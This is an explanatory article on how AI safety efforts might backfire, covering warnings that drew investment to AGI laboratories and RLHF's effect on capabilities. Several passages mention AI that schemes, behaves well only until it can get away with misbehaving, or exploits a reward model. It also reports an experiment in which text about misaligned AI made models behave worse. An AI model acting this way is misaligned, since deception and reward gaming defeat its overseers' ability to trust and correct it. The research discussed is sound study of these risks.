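# Warning signs that an action meant to make AI safer could do the opposite

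## What does it mean for a safety effort to do more harm than good?

AI safety is a field of research, policy and advocacy that tries to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, such as accidents, deliberate misuse and the loss of human control over very capable systems. Much of it focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans. People in the field have warned the public about AGI, developed methods for making AI models behave as their makers intend (alignment research), and funded or founded AI companies in the hope of steering them.

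Critics, many of them inside the field, argue that some safety efforts increased the danger. Publicity about AGI may have attracted people who wanted to build it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of which outputs are better, began as safety research, and companies now use it in making commercial chatbots. A philanthropic funder gave money to the AI laboratory OpenAI in exchange for a board seat, and the money may have sped up the laboratory more than the seat restrained it.

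Each of these is a possible sign reversal, meaning an action that people expected to reduce a risk but that leaves the risk higher overall than it would have been without the action. "Sign" refers to whether the total effect is positive or negative.

### Compared with what?

The counterfactual is what would have happened if nobody had taken the action. In *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, written for the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel (2018) give the example of a first-year medical student who finds an injured pedestrian, announces that they know first aid and starts treating the person. A passerby who was about to call an ambulance sees that someone has taken charge and doesn't call. The patient may now get worse care than if the student had stayed out of it, even though everything an onlooker could see was helpful.

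Nobody can observe what would have happened without a particular research program or law, so people have to argue for an answer, and that leaves room for convenient arguments. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, contends that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities. He complains that researchers can easily rationalize a favored project because there are so many ways the future could go or the past could have gone. But he does not claim to be confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, since that would take a kind of large-scale reasoning he says he can't do reliably.

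### Benefits minus harms

A simple subtraction keeps the cases apart:

net effect = direct benefit − induced harms

The direct benefit is the reduction in risk that the action was meant to bring. The induced harms are the increases in risk it causes in other ways, such as by speeding up AI progress, creating misplaced confidence, or drawing money away from better projects. Both terms count only changes from what would have happened without the action.

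An effort that merely fails, like a policy report that nobody reads, does almost no good or harm. An effort with a harmful side effect can still help overall, as most medicines do. Sign reversal requires the harms to exceed the benefit. Even a useless project can do net harm if it absorbs staff and money that would have done good elsewhere, because that loss counts among the harms. People disagree about how often real reversals happen. Ngo uses the word "pessimization" for producing the opposite of one's stated goals. A reply, *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure*, argues that ordinary failures explain most of the supposed cases among activist movements.

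Suppose a research group builds a tool that catches one kind of dangerous behavior in AI models, and estimates that it will lower the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points. The tool also makes models more dependable and so easier to sell. The group therefore expects companies to release powerful models three months earlier, and each month of lost preparation adds half a percentage point of risk. On these estimates, the tool lowers the risk by half a percentage point overall, but if the releases came five months earlier instead of three, it would raise the risk by half a point.

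net effect = 2 − (3 × 0.5) = +0.5 points

If the speed-up turns out to be five months and nothing else changes:

net effect = 2 − (5 × 0.5) = −0.5 points

If the speed-up is four months instead of three, the tool's net benefit falls to zero, and nobody knows how to measure the speed-up to within a month. Overestimating the tool's usefulness matters too. If the direct benefit is 1.4 points instead of 2, even a three-month speed-up makes things slightly worse. These errors can change the sign of the net effect because it is a small difference between two larger numbers.

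The same example shows that a safety effort can do more harm than good even if the decision to pursue it was reasonable. Suppose the group had good grounds for thinking that the speed-up would be between one and five months, with every value equally likely. The average is three months, so releasing the tool reduces risk in expectation, even though there is a one in four chance that the speed-up exceeds four months and the tool does harm. If the speed-up turned out to be five months, the group would have been unlucky, but its decision would still have been reasonable. The decision would have been unreasonable if companies had already told the group that they were holding back their next models until such a tool existed, and the group had ignored them. 80,000 Hours leaves sheer bad luck out of its discussion because nothing can be done about it.

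Sometimes a safety effort does harm because it succeeds. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which better alignment makes a system safe enough that its developer wants to deploy it, but still too dangerous from society's point of view. Stephen Casper, a researcher on AI safeguards and governance, goes further in a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, saying he would halt research on aligning superhuman systems with their creators' goals. He borrows the Jevons paradox from economics, in which a more efficient steam engine burns less coal per mile but is cheaper to run, so people may use it so much more that total coal consumption rises. Similarly, if alignment research halved the risk from each powerful system and companies responded by deploying three times as many, total risk would rise by half. The argument works only if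 deployment grows faster than the risk per system falls. Casper finds that plausible, but it is a conjecture about how companies behave.

### Five possible warning signs

A warning sign is a feature that people can see before an action is taken and that, according to those who propose it, makes a sign reversal more likely. Five come up repeatedly in arguments over the past cases:

1. The action draws attention to AGI, and so may reach people who respond by trying to build it.
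2. It produces knowledge that also makes AI systems more powerful.
3. Its benefit depends on somebody being able to control an organization later, for instance through a board seat.
4. It creates incentives, such as a need for revenue, that can gradually pull an organization away from its founding purpose.
5. It is hard or impossible to undo.

An action can carry several of these and still do good.

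### Doubts inside the field

People who work on AI safety have worried about accidental harm for years. In 2018, Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer gave a talk to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. They began by pointing out that people choose projects whose visible effects look positive, but don't screen the less obvious, second-order effects in the same way.

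The article by Wiblin and Lempel, from the same year, lists six kinds of accidental harm, from most to least obvious. The first is a mistake made through lack of expertise or judgment. The second is reputational harm, where one failure discredits a whole field. As an example, a later revision adds the collapse of FTX, whose chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he was earning money to give it away. Third, a project can divert money, people and attention from better uses. Fourth, it can lock in a poor early choice, as 80,000 Hours did when it sought easy publicity for the idea of taking a well-paid job to donate, and then could not get rid of the association. Fifth, it can crowd out others, who assume that somebody is already handling the problem. Sixth, it can make coordination harder by adding people to a field. The article covers all kinds of attempts to do good, but it describes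 AI policy and strategy as perhaps the riskiest area that 80,000 Hours recommends, because success there is hard to measure and the groups involved have conflicting interests.

Technical researchers have voiced similar concerns about their own results. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) studies how to train a language model to be helpful, honest and harmless. It warns that its comparisons of how models improve with scale might help others raise capabilities without regard for safety, and that people might treat progress on alignment as an excuse for carelessness.

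Holden Karnofsky co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work. He had joined the AI company Anthropic by the time Wiblin interviewed him in October 2025 for 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Wiblin asked whether anyone could be 60% confident that a well-defined safety project was beneficial, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky thought they were "worse than 51/49", and expected the figure to get closer to "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny amount, as people took more considerations into account. He said even research on detecting whether an AI is scheming could do harm if it drew people away from an approach that would have worked, or made them think the problem was closer to being solved than it was.

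He meant effects on the whole long-run future, over billions of years. For narrower aims he accepted that 60/40 could be reasonable. He also agreed that doubling all the safety work at once would probably have better odds than 51 to 49, because individual errors partly cancel out. The arithmetic supports this, at least for very large numbers of projects. If 100 projects of equal size each have an independent 51% chance of helping and otherwise do harm, the chance that the helpful ones outnumber the harmful ones is only about 54%. With 10,000 projects it is about 98%. But real safety projects are far from independent. They share funders and assumptions, and if a shared assumption is wrong, many of them fail in the same way.

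Karnofsky has a stake in the question because his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which critics accuse of encouraging the race toward AGI. That accusation is harder to press if nobody can be confident whether any action does more good than harm. But he applied the same doubt to himself, saying he has to live with the possibility that his own impact will turn out negative. He still thinks AI is probably the most important thing to work on.

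Elias Schmied's *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (June 2026) starts from Karnofsky's remarks. The list includes bad regulation, conflict between great powers, false reassurance, a loss of integrity as the field grows, and faster AI progress. Schmied also notes that safety activity contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He still puts the chance that AI safety has been net positive so far at "maybe 60%", a figure he holds loosely. This is compatible with Karnofsky's near-even odds, which apply to one person's project and its effect on the far future. Both figures are personal judgments that aren't derived from data.

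The five warning signs turn up unevenly in these lists:

| Warning sign | 80,000 Hours | Guest and colleagues | Schmied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to AGI | Publicizing a threat can alert bad actors | Alignment work can raise interest in building more capable AI | Raising awareness can speed up AI |
| Knowledge that advances capabilities | Not listed | Listed first of four problems | Listed, with RLHF as the historical example |
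| Counting on later control | Not listed | Not listed | Implied at most, by the founding of three AI companies |
| Incentive drift | In part: fast growth can break down norms | Not listed | In part: growth can erode integrity |
| Irreversibility | Listed, as locking in poor choices | In part: advice to keep deployments correctable | Not listed |

The evidence is weakest for incentive drift and for counting on later control. Both concern what happens inside organizations over several years, and the evidence comes mostly from the histories of a few AI companies.

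### Harms that the five signs miss

Political polarization is one omission. Schmied lists it twice, once as a result of activism and once as a danger of governance work in general. Karnofsky thinks AI is unusually prone to it. He pointed out that almost everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, whereas any proposal in AI faces some coalition that wants the exact opposite.

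A safety effort can also do harm by helping to concentrate power. A method that makes a model obey its developer works just as well for a developer with bad aims, which Guest and colleagues call the "bad principal problem". Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is already happening. They cite reports that China's internet regulator requires AI companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse to answer, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers can train a model to refuse these prompts with the same techniques they use to make it refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, but they want researchers to plan for its misuse.

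Concentration of power also shows that whether an action helps or harms can depend on which risk a person fears more. The compilation *Quotes* reproduces a November 2025 exchange between Wiblin and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. Toner said that some people worried about catastrophe want only a few AI developers, because a small group can coordinate and is easier to regulate, but that this would put a very powerful technology in very few hands. Wiblin replied that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Someone near the top of that range would see limiting the number of developers as a painful necessity, while someone near the bottom would expect it to create more risk than it removes.

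## Does warning people about AGI encourage them to build it?

Anyone who warns that AGI could destroy humanity is also claiming that AGI is possible and would be enormously powerful. A listener can believe both claims but dismiss the danger, or conclude that it is manageable in the right hands, usually their own. If that listener has money, technical talent or influence over a government, the warning may speed up AGI development.

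A warning about AGI leads someone to help build it only if they find the warning credible, are more impressed by AGI's power than by its danger, and have the means to act. They must also not have been heading for AGI already, or the warning changed nothing. Each condition rules out many people, but a warning can backfire even if only a few meet all four. Suppose a lecture on AI risk reaches 1,000 people, and 20 of them become safety researchers while one finances a new AGI laboratory. The lecture did more harm than good if the laboratory adds more risk than the 20 researchers remove.

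### Attention hazards

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. An obvious example is publishing the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A subtler kind is the attention hazard, where drawing attention to an idea raises the risk even though anyone could already have looked it up.

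Bostrom explains that a person who wants to do harm has to search through countless methods to find the most effective ones, which takes work. If defenders talk constantly about attacks with viruses, an enemy can infer that viruses are likely to be more effective than conventional explosives. The more accurately the defenders identify their worst weaknesses, the more of the search they do for the attacker.

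Keeping quiet about an idea can also backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt to hide it may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom gave the example of *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also conceded that studying risks to humanity's survival might do more harm than good, though he liked to believe that it helps on balance. His paper lists ways information can hurt people but does not estimate how often each one occurs.

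An al-Qaeda message from April 15, 1999, fits the definition closely. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the organization, wrote to its military chief, Muhammad Atif, about a book he was reading on biological weapons. He wrote that despite the weapons' extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to ..." by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make from easily available materials. A journalist found the message on a computer he bought in Kabul, and René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reproduce it in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

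Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri may have had William Cohen in mind. Cohen, then the US defense secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, thought instead that al-Qaeda's interest began with the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two accounts are compatible, since an attack can lead a group to consider a type of weapon and an official's alarm can then make it a higher priority. But al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had little reason to credit American officials falsely.

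Biological weapons had al-Qaeda's attention, but the group made little progress toward producing one. Atif and al-Zawahiri started their program in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The microbiologist they recruited could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor had to abandon the laboratory when the US-led intervention in Afghanistan began in October 2001.

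The al-Qaeda case differs from AGI in two ways. Al-Qaeda wanted to cause harm, whereas people who hear warnings about AGI and then build it mostly want its benefits, or want to build it before somebody worse does. An attention hazard in AI can therefore arise even if nobody intends harm. The people building AGI have also had far more money than al-Qaeda did.

### DeepMind's first investors

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for about two decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. He founded the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in 2010 he helped DeepMind find its first large investor.

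At the time, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were looking for money to start an AGI company in Britain, and few people were interested in AI of any kind. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 80 people, reports that all three had some connection to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time).

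Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, MIRI's president, confirm the outline in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that MIRI introduced Hassabis and Legg to their first major funder at a conference it organized, and they list this among effects they now regard "with ambivalence or regret". The reviewer who quotes the passage in *Book Review* largely agrees with the book but is harsher on this point, and thinks MIRI's efforts "backfired spectacularly".

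Nothing in these accounts suggests that a warning persuaded Thiel to invest. MIRI contributed by bringing together people who took AGI seriously and people with money. That is a side effect of building a movement, and it would have happened even if every speech at the conference had been about danger.

Elon Musk's investment looks much more like a response to a warning. About two years after the meeting with Thiel, Hassabis toured Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and had lunch with Musk. Musk said he wanted to colonize Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there and destroy them too. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk was speechless because he had not considered that danger, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

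He heard this warning from a man who was building AGI and needed funds, which complicates the charge against safety advocates. DeepMind's founders believed that their understanding of the risks made them uniquely able to protect the world from them. Someone who believes this may be entirely sincere when they spread alarm about AGI and raise money to build it in the same conversation.

### The founding of OpenAI

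Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Musk lost what influence he had there. In July 2015, at his birthday party, he argued late into the night with Google's chief executive, Larry Page, who looked forward to humans merging with intelligent machines and called Musk a "specieist" for favoring humans. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Sam Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, and several AI researchers. OpenAI launched that December.

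Altman and Musk had been discussing AGI for some time. Both feared that Google would stay dominant, and they imagined a nonprofit laboratory as an ethical counterweight (Bajekal and Perrigo, 2023, *CEO of the Year 2023*, *Time*). Prominent investors, again including Thiel, pledged $1 billion, but only $130 million had arrived by 2019. A former employee told *Time* that the company sees the technology as inevitable and reasons that OpenAI has to win the race in order to control how it enters society. Altman disputes that OpenAI needs to outpace its rivals. But for anyone who does reason this way, a more frightening account of AGI is a stronger reason to hurry.

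On February 3, 2023, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the tweet, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize, according to *DoomsdAI*, the Indian newspaper DT Next's reprint of a *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky.

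Altman co-founded OpenAI, so his account of why it began deserves weight. But he was also needling a critic who regards companies like his as a threat to everyone alive, and no one could know whether Yudkowsky had done more than "anyone else". The more modest claim that Yudkowsky's ideas influenced the founders fits the rest of the record. Fearing that Google will control AGI makes little sense unless one already thinks AGI is feasible and dangerous, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom had spent years arguing that it is both.

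The evidence that warnings attracted talent is more anecdotal. Issawiki's *Unintended consequences of AI safety advocacy argument against AI safety* collects remarks by Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, who wrote that many of the most talented people he knew working on AGI "seem to have gotten interested in part due to AI safety arguments". He named Bostrom as an influence, and thought the result was faster progress with little gain in safety. Alexander Berger, who helped run Open Philanthropy, cited Nielsen's view as a plausible account of how well-meant warnings could do harm, without endorsing it. He said he had not seen effective altruists grapple with it much. The reporter who profiled Yudkowsky routinely meets employees of leading AI companies who say that Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction, written to teach clear reasoning, inspired their choice of career. Some of them presumably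 work on safety, but nobody has counted how many.

### What advocates expected at the time

Advocates did argue about publicity at the time, but mostly about whether it would work. In the 2013 post *MIRI strategy*, a contributor to LessWrong, the online forum where many of Yudkowsky's readers gathered, asked why MIRI had not produced a pamphlet or video to persuade ordinary people that AI was dangerous. The contributor wanted to reach a million people. They said a mathematical breakthrough could be counterproductive by shortening the time to AI, but listed no such drawback for publicity.

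Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, replied that pamphlets suit charities that dig wells in Africa but not MIRI, whose ideas are too unfamiliar. MIRI had once tried a four-page pamphlet, and "it accomplished nothing". Another reply roughly estimated that gaining five useful recruits might take 1,000 pamphlets about wells or 100,000 about self-improving AI. Both sides considered the cost per convert, but neither accounted for readers who might find the pamphlet convincing and go on to build self-improving AI.

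Some remarks in the thread look different in hindsight. Muehlhauser said that MIRI's early appeals had mostly attracted people with an "interest in future technology", who then reacted to the arguments more or less at random. He also said he had recently given his standard talk on AI risk at Facebook and two other technology companies. Another participant, who worked on AGI, wrote that researchers like him were already paying attention to MIRI and remained unconvinced that they should change what they were doing.

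A year later, Muehlhauser (2014), in *Will AGI surprise the world?*, disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether society would ever notice AGI coming. Yudkowsky expected outsiders to see each new advance as one more press release, while the same small group kept worrying. Muehlhauser predicted that once prestigious scientists said AGI was plausibly two to six decades away, policymakers and funders would begin to respond, much as they had to global warming in the late 1980s. But he thought leaders would generally know AGI was coming and still fail to coordinate, because it "lends itself to arms races". He expected both awareness and a race, but did not suggest that awareness would cause the race.

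One commenter on Muehlhauser's post wrote that Musk seemed to share MIRI's fears and that Thiel, a major donor to MIRI, probably did too. The commenter argued that if they became convinced that everything they cared about depended on some policy, they would very likely get it enacted, and suggested that perhaps somebody should one day ask them to save the world. The following year, Musk co-founded an AGI laboratory and Thiel pledged money to it.

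By May 2017 a LessWrong contributor was arguing that an arms race would start sooner if the public stopped laughing at AGI as something from the *Terminator* films and came to see it as a contest whose winner could take over the world. Safety research would then have less time to catch up. The contributor wasn't sure of the argument and noted that mainstream attention also brings researchers and government money.

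The replies were skeptical. One commenter thought awareness would affect safety research much more directly than it would affect the chance of a race, and asked why informed political leaders would be more likely to compete than to cooperate, since advocates were spreading awareness of the risk and not of the capability. The contributor replied that atomic scientists had spoken out and failed to prevent the nuclear arms race. Another commenter doubted that LessWrong's readers could influence mainstream opinion. Someone also proposed educating AGI researchers about the danger and leaving the general public alone. But DeepMind and OpenAI grew out of private conversations among people who already took AGI seriously, so a rule against mass publicity would not have prevented either.

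### Would somebody have built it anyway?

The documented links show that safety advocates took part in these events, but not that the events depended on them. Commenters on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, a LessWrong post which argues that doom warnings and AI progress feed each other, raise this problem in the case of Shane Legg. He had won a prize from MIRI's predecessor and commented on its strategy, which makes him look like someone safety advocates recruited. But he also popularized the term AGI and wrote technical papers on the subject. One commenter concluded that Legg and the early LessWrong writers came from the same intellectual circles, so neither needed the other to become interested. Hassabis told the *Times* that he had spent a year preparing for his meeting with Thiel. A founder that determined might have found another investor, though there were not many to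 choose from in 2010.

The strongest rival cause is the success of deep learning, the method of training large artificial neural networks that underlies today's AI. In the fall of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his students published a paper on a network that recognized everyday objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese company Baidu offered the three of them $12 million. Hinton then held an auction. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and, briefly, DeepMind bid, and Google won at $44 million. By the end of that year Google and Facebook were also trying to buy DeepMind. The companies had seen that the technology worked, and Metz and colleagues do not trace any of this bidding to warnings about extinction.

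The sums involved support the same reading. Thiel's group invested about $2.25 million after Yudkowsky's introduction. Google paid $650 million for DeepMind, nearly 300 times as much, after Page saw a demonstration of its software playing Atari games. Demonstrations seem to have been far better than warnings at attracting large investors. Nate Soares, posting as So8res after the release of GPT-4, praised DeepMind for apparently toning down its publicity from 2016 onward, since he thought excitement about AGI draws in investment. He thought DeepMind had probably given up some of its competitive position by being less public.

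AlphaGo is a weaker rival explanation than it first appears. DeepMind's program beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, ten years earlier than most researchers had expected, while 200 million people watched online. The match surely convinced many people that AI was advancing quickly, but it can't explain OpenAI's founding, which happened three months earlier. And DeepMind built AlphaGo, so if Yudkowsky's introduction was essential to DeepMind, it was essential to AlphaGo too.

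OpenAI is a harder case of the same problem. Its founders were reacting to Google's purchase of DeepMind, so early help to DeepMind could have produced two laboratories instead of one. But Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind OpenAI's GPT models, and Microsoft paid for the computing power. A commenter on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities* accepted that Yudkowsky may have been important to OpenAI's founding, but doubted that OpenAI had been pivotal for AI progress. OpenAI probably was pivotal for at least the timing of public releases, since Google hurried to release its own chatbot after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

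State interest is the part of the mechanism that this history supports least. Before OpenAI turned to Microsoft, Altman sought funding from the US government, which had paid for the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. He told *Time* that the chances of getting it turned out to be "exactly zero". Years of warnings about AGI had not yet persuaded the government to pay for it.

This suggests that advocates had the most influence between about 2010 and 2012, when AGI was a fringe subject and a single introduction could decide whether a company got started. After that, commercial incentives were strong enough to drive the field by themselves. A warning is an attention hazard only if it alerts people to something they hadn't noticed, and companies racing to build AGI have already noticed it.

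Even if the warnings sped up AGI development, they may not have made the outcome worse. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, the first companies to approach AGI might have had founders who had never thought about the dangers. DeepMind's founders would not sell to Google until it agreed to keep their technology out of military use and put AGI under an independent ethics board. They turned down a larger personal payout from Facebook, which refused those conditions. Yudkowsky rejects this argument and has written that OpenAI's launch wrecked humanity's chances of survival.

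### Warnings that restrain

Advocates can't win laws or treaties to limit AGI without explaining why it is dangerous, which includes explaining how powerful it would be. One commenter on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities* argued that if talking about a danger always speeds it up more than it restrains it, the problem was never solvable. If advocates stayed silent, people would still build AGI, only somewhat later and with nobody prepared for it.

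Warnings can also be used against the people who issue them. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal reported that month, in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Altman, for example, has compared his product to pandemics and nuclear war, which will make it awkward for him to tell a judge that the danger is far-fetched. The suit may well fail, but it depends on statements that executives would have had less reason to make if nobody had spent the previous two decades warning about AI.

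So the same warning can inspire a founder in 2012 and support a lawsuit in 2026. One rich listener can be enough to speed up a small field, but restraining a large industry takes voters, courts or governments, which move slowly. If that is right, warnings tend to do harm before they do good, and anyone who judged them in 2016 would have been too pessimistic if the restraints eventually work.

### Warnings as training data

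Warnings about AI now also reach language models, an audience that Bostrom's 2011 definition did not account for. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet. That text includes decades of essays and fiction about AIs that deceive people and seize power. A model that learns from it how AIs typically behave might behave the same way, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

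Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied how much of the training text discussed AIs behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more likely to behave badly in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

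Because the researchers controlled the training text, this experiment provides better causal evidence than anything in the history of DeepMind and OpenAI, where nobody can test what would have happened without the 2010 introduction to Thiel. But the evidence is also narrower. The documents were synthetic, and the researchers deliberately increased their share of the training data, so the experiment doesn't estimate how much harm a particular book or blog post does. The models were also small by commercial standards.

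This form of the hazard is also easier to fix, because an AI company chooses its training data, while an advocate can't choose which billionaires read an essay. The company can leave out some of the stories about treacherous machines, or add many more about machines that behave well, without advocates having to stop publishing.

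## Did research on learning from human feedback speed up AI more than it made AI safer?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual example of safety research with a large capability externality, meaning the research also made AI systems more powerful or led to powerful systems sooner. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that RLHF could work with modern AI, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

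### How RLHF works

A language model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given. If someone types a question, it may answer or add more questions, since both patterns occur on the internet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned such a model, GPT-3, into InstructGPT, which does what users ask.

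First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and GPT-3 learned to produce similar ones. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, involves no reinforcement learning.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a person prefers A is

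P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance that a person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read them, which is why a few tens of thousands of ranked prompts are enough. But the reward model is only an approximation of human judgment, and a language model trained hard against it will find answers that it overrates. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

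reward = r − β × log(p_new / p_start)

p_start is the probability the model gave the answer before this stage, p_new is the probability it gives now, and β sets how strong the penalty is. If β is 0.1 and an answer has become 100 times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × ln(100), or about 0.46 points.

### Why safety researchers wanted it

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a formula for the reward, which is easy for a game with a score but hard for most things people want. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. If the reward were a simple formula based on the robot's sensors, the robot would probably learn to satisfy the formula while leaving the egg uncooked. They linked this problem to worries raised by Bostrom and others about AI systems with the wrong objectives,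 and thought that a way to tell these systems what people actually want would be a significant step toward addressing those worries.

Paul Christiano, the lead author, did not expect RLHF to be enough for very capable systems, because people are bad at judging the consequences of complicated actions and a system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. He wanted to move on to methods that help people judge, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human. Like RLHF, these methods learn from expensive human judgments. Most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that this was impractical, and RLHF was meant to show that it could work.

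The commercial potential was evident. Christiano and his co-authors wrote in their opening paragraph that removing the need for a hand-written reward would greatly expand the possible impact of reinforcement learning. Anyone checking for the second warning sign, knowledge that also advances capabilities, could have found it there.

### What the experiments showed

In the 2017 experiments, people watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. On eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match a system trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the system did well at some but never got past the first level of *Qbert*. It isn't clear how anyone would write a reward formula for a backflip, but the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons that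 took less than an hour.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. At the US minimum wage, the labor for an Atari game cost about $36, and the computing cost $25. Other groups had been training systems on human ratings since at least 2011, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, but on much simpler tasks. Christiano's group made the method cheap enough for modern systems.

The InstructGPT experiments showed that RLHF could improve a company's product with little extra computing. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The final training stage for the large model took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang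 and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, RLHF improved helpfulness more than making a model 100 times larger, and that aligning existing models was a better investment than training bigger ones.

The small model was more useful to customers, but it contained no more knowledge than GPT-3. RLHF lowered scores on some standard language tests until the researchers adjusted the method. The comparison also includes the effect of the imitation stage, so it overstates the effect of RLHF.

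Safety also improved modestly. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. But when asked to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3, because it was better at following instructions. The researchers had prioritized helpfulness to the user over harmlessness during training.

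### The dispute of January 2023

Two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano, who had left OpenAI in early 2021, published a defense of his work on RLHF. He argued that others would soon have done the same thing, since several people at OpenAI were already interested in reinforcement learning and someone would almost certainly have tried it on language models. He also argued that RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially, because imitation worked nearly as well and companies could use cruder tricks to fix obvious problems. And he thought the work had made later alignment research possible, since debate and similar methods use the same technical ingredients and researchers could now study RLHF's failures in real systems instead of arguing about hypothetical ones.

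He added that holding RLHF back could have made things worse, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled by the claim that RLHF mattered little commercially. He saw RLHF as roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, was equivalent to on the order of $10 billion of added investment in AI capabilities, and he credited most of that to RLHF. He also didn't think others were about to do it. The only other lab he knew of that had set up RLHF was Anthropic, which was largely made up of the same people.

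Christiano replied that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse directly with users, made it much easier to try, and built it on a better underlying model than GPT-3. He said the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come, and would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also argued that if ChatGPT gets credit for $10 billion of AI investment, then OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and the invention of the transformer deserve credit for large sums too, and the total soon exceeds all the variation in investment to be explained.

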